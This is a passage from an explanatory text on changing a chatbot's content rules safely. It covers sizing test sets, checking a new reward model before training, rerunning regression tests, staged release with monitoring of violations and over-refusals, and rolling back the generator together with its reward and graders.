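The second set should be large. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and one in a thousand contains the forbidden joke. An update that fixes all 1,000 of these but wrongly changes 1% of the rest affects 9,990 other conversations.

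The developer then follows these steps:

1. Score both sets with the new reward before training the generator. Mu and colleagues made a similar check by counting how often their reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one on examples kept out of the fitting. It is much cheaper to find a misread clause at this stage.
2. Retrain the generator, or start selecting among its outputs, and run the same prompts through the complete system.
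3. Rerun the tests for all the older rules, including those with no connection to the change, because forgetting can appear anywhere.
4. Release the new version to a small share of users and compare violations, over-refusals and complaints with those of the previous version.
5. If the results cross a limit set in advance, restore the previous version, including its reward and graders. Restoring only the generator would leave the new graders reporting a flood of violations of a rule that it never learned.

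A rollback also brings back the behaviour that the new standard forbids. That may be tolerable for a matter of taste, but if a new law requires the change, the developer can't return to the old behaviour and should have a filter for the new clause ready before the release begins. Every confirmed mistake is then added to one of the two sets of cases that the next version has to pass.
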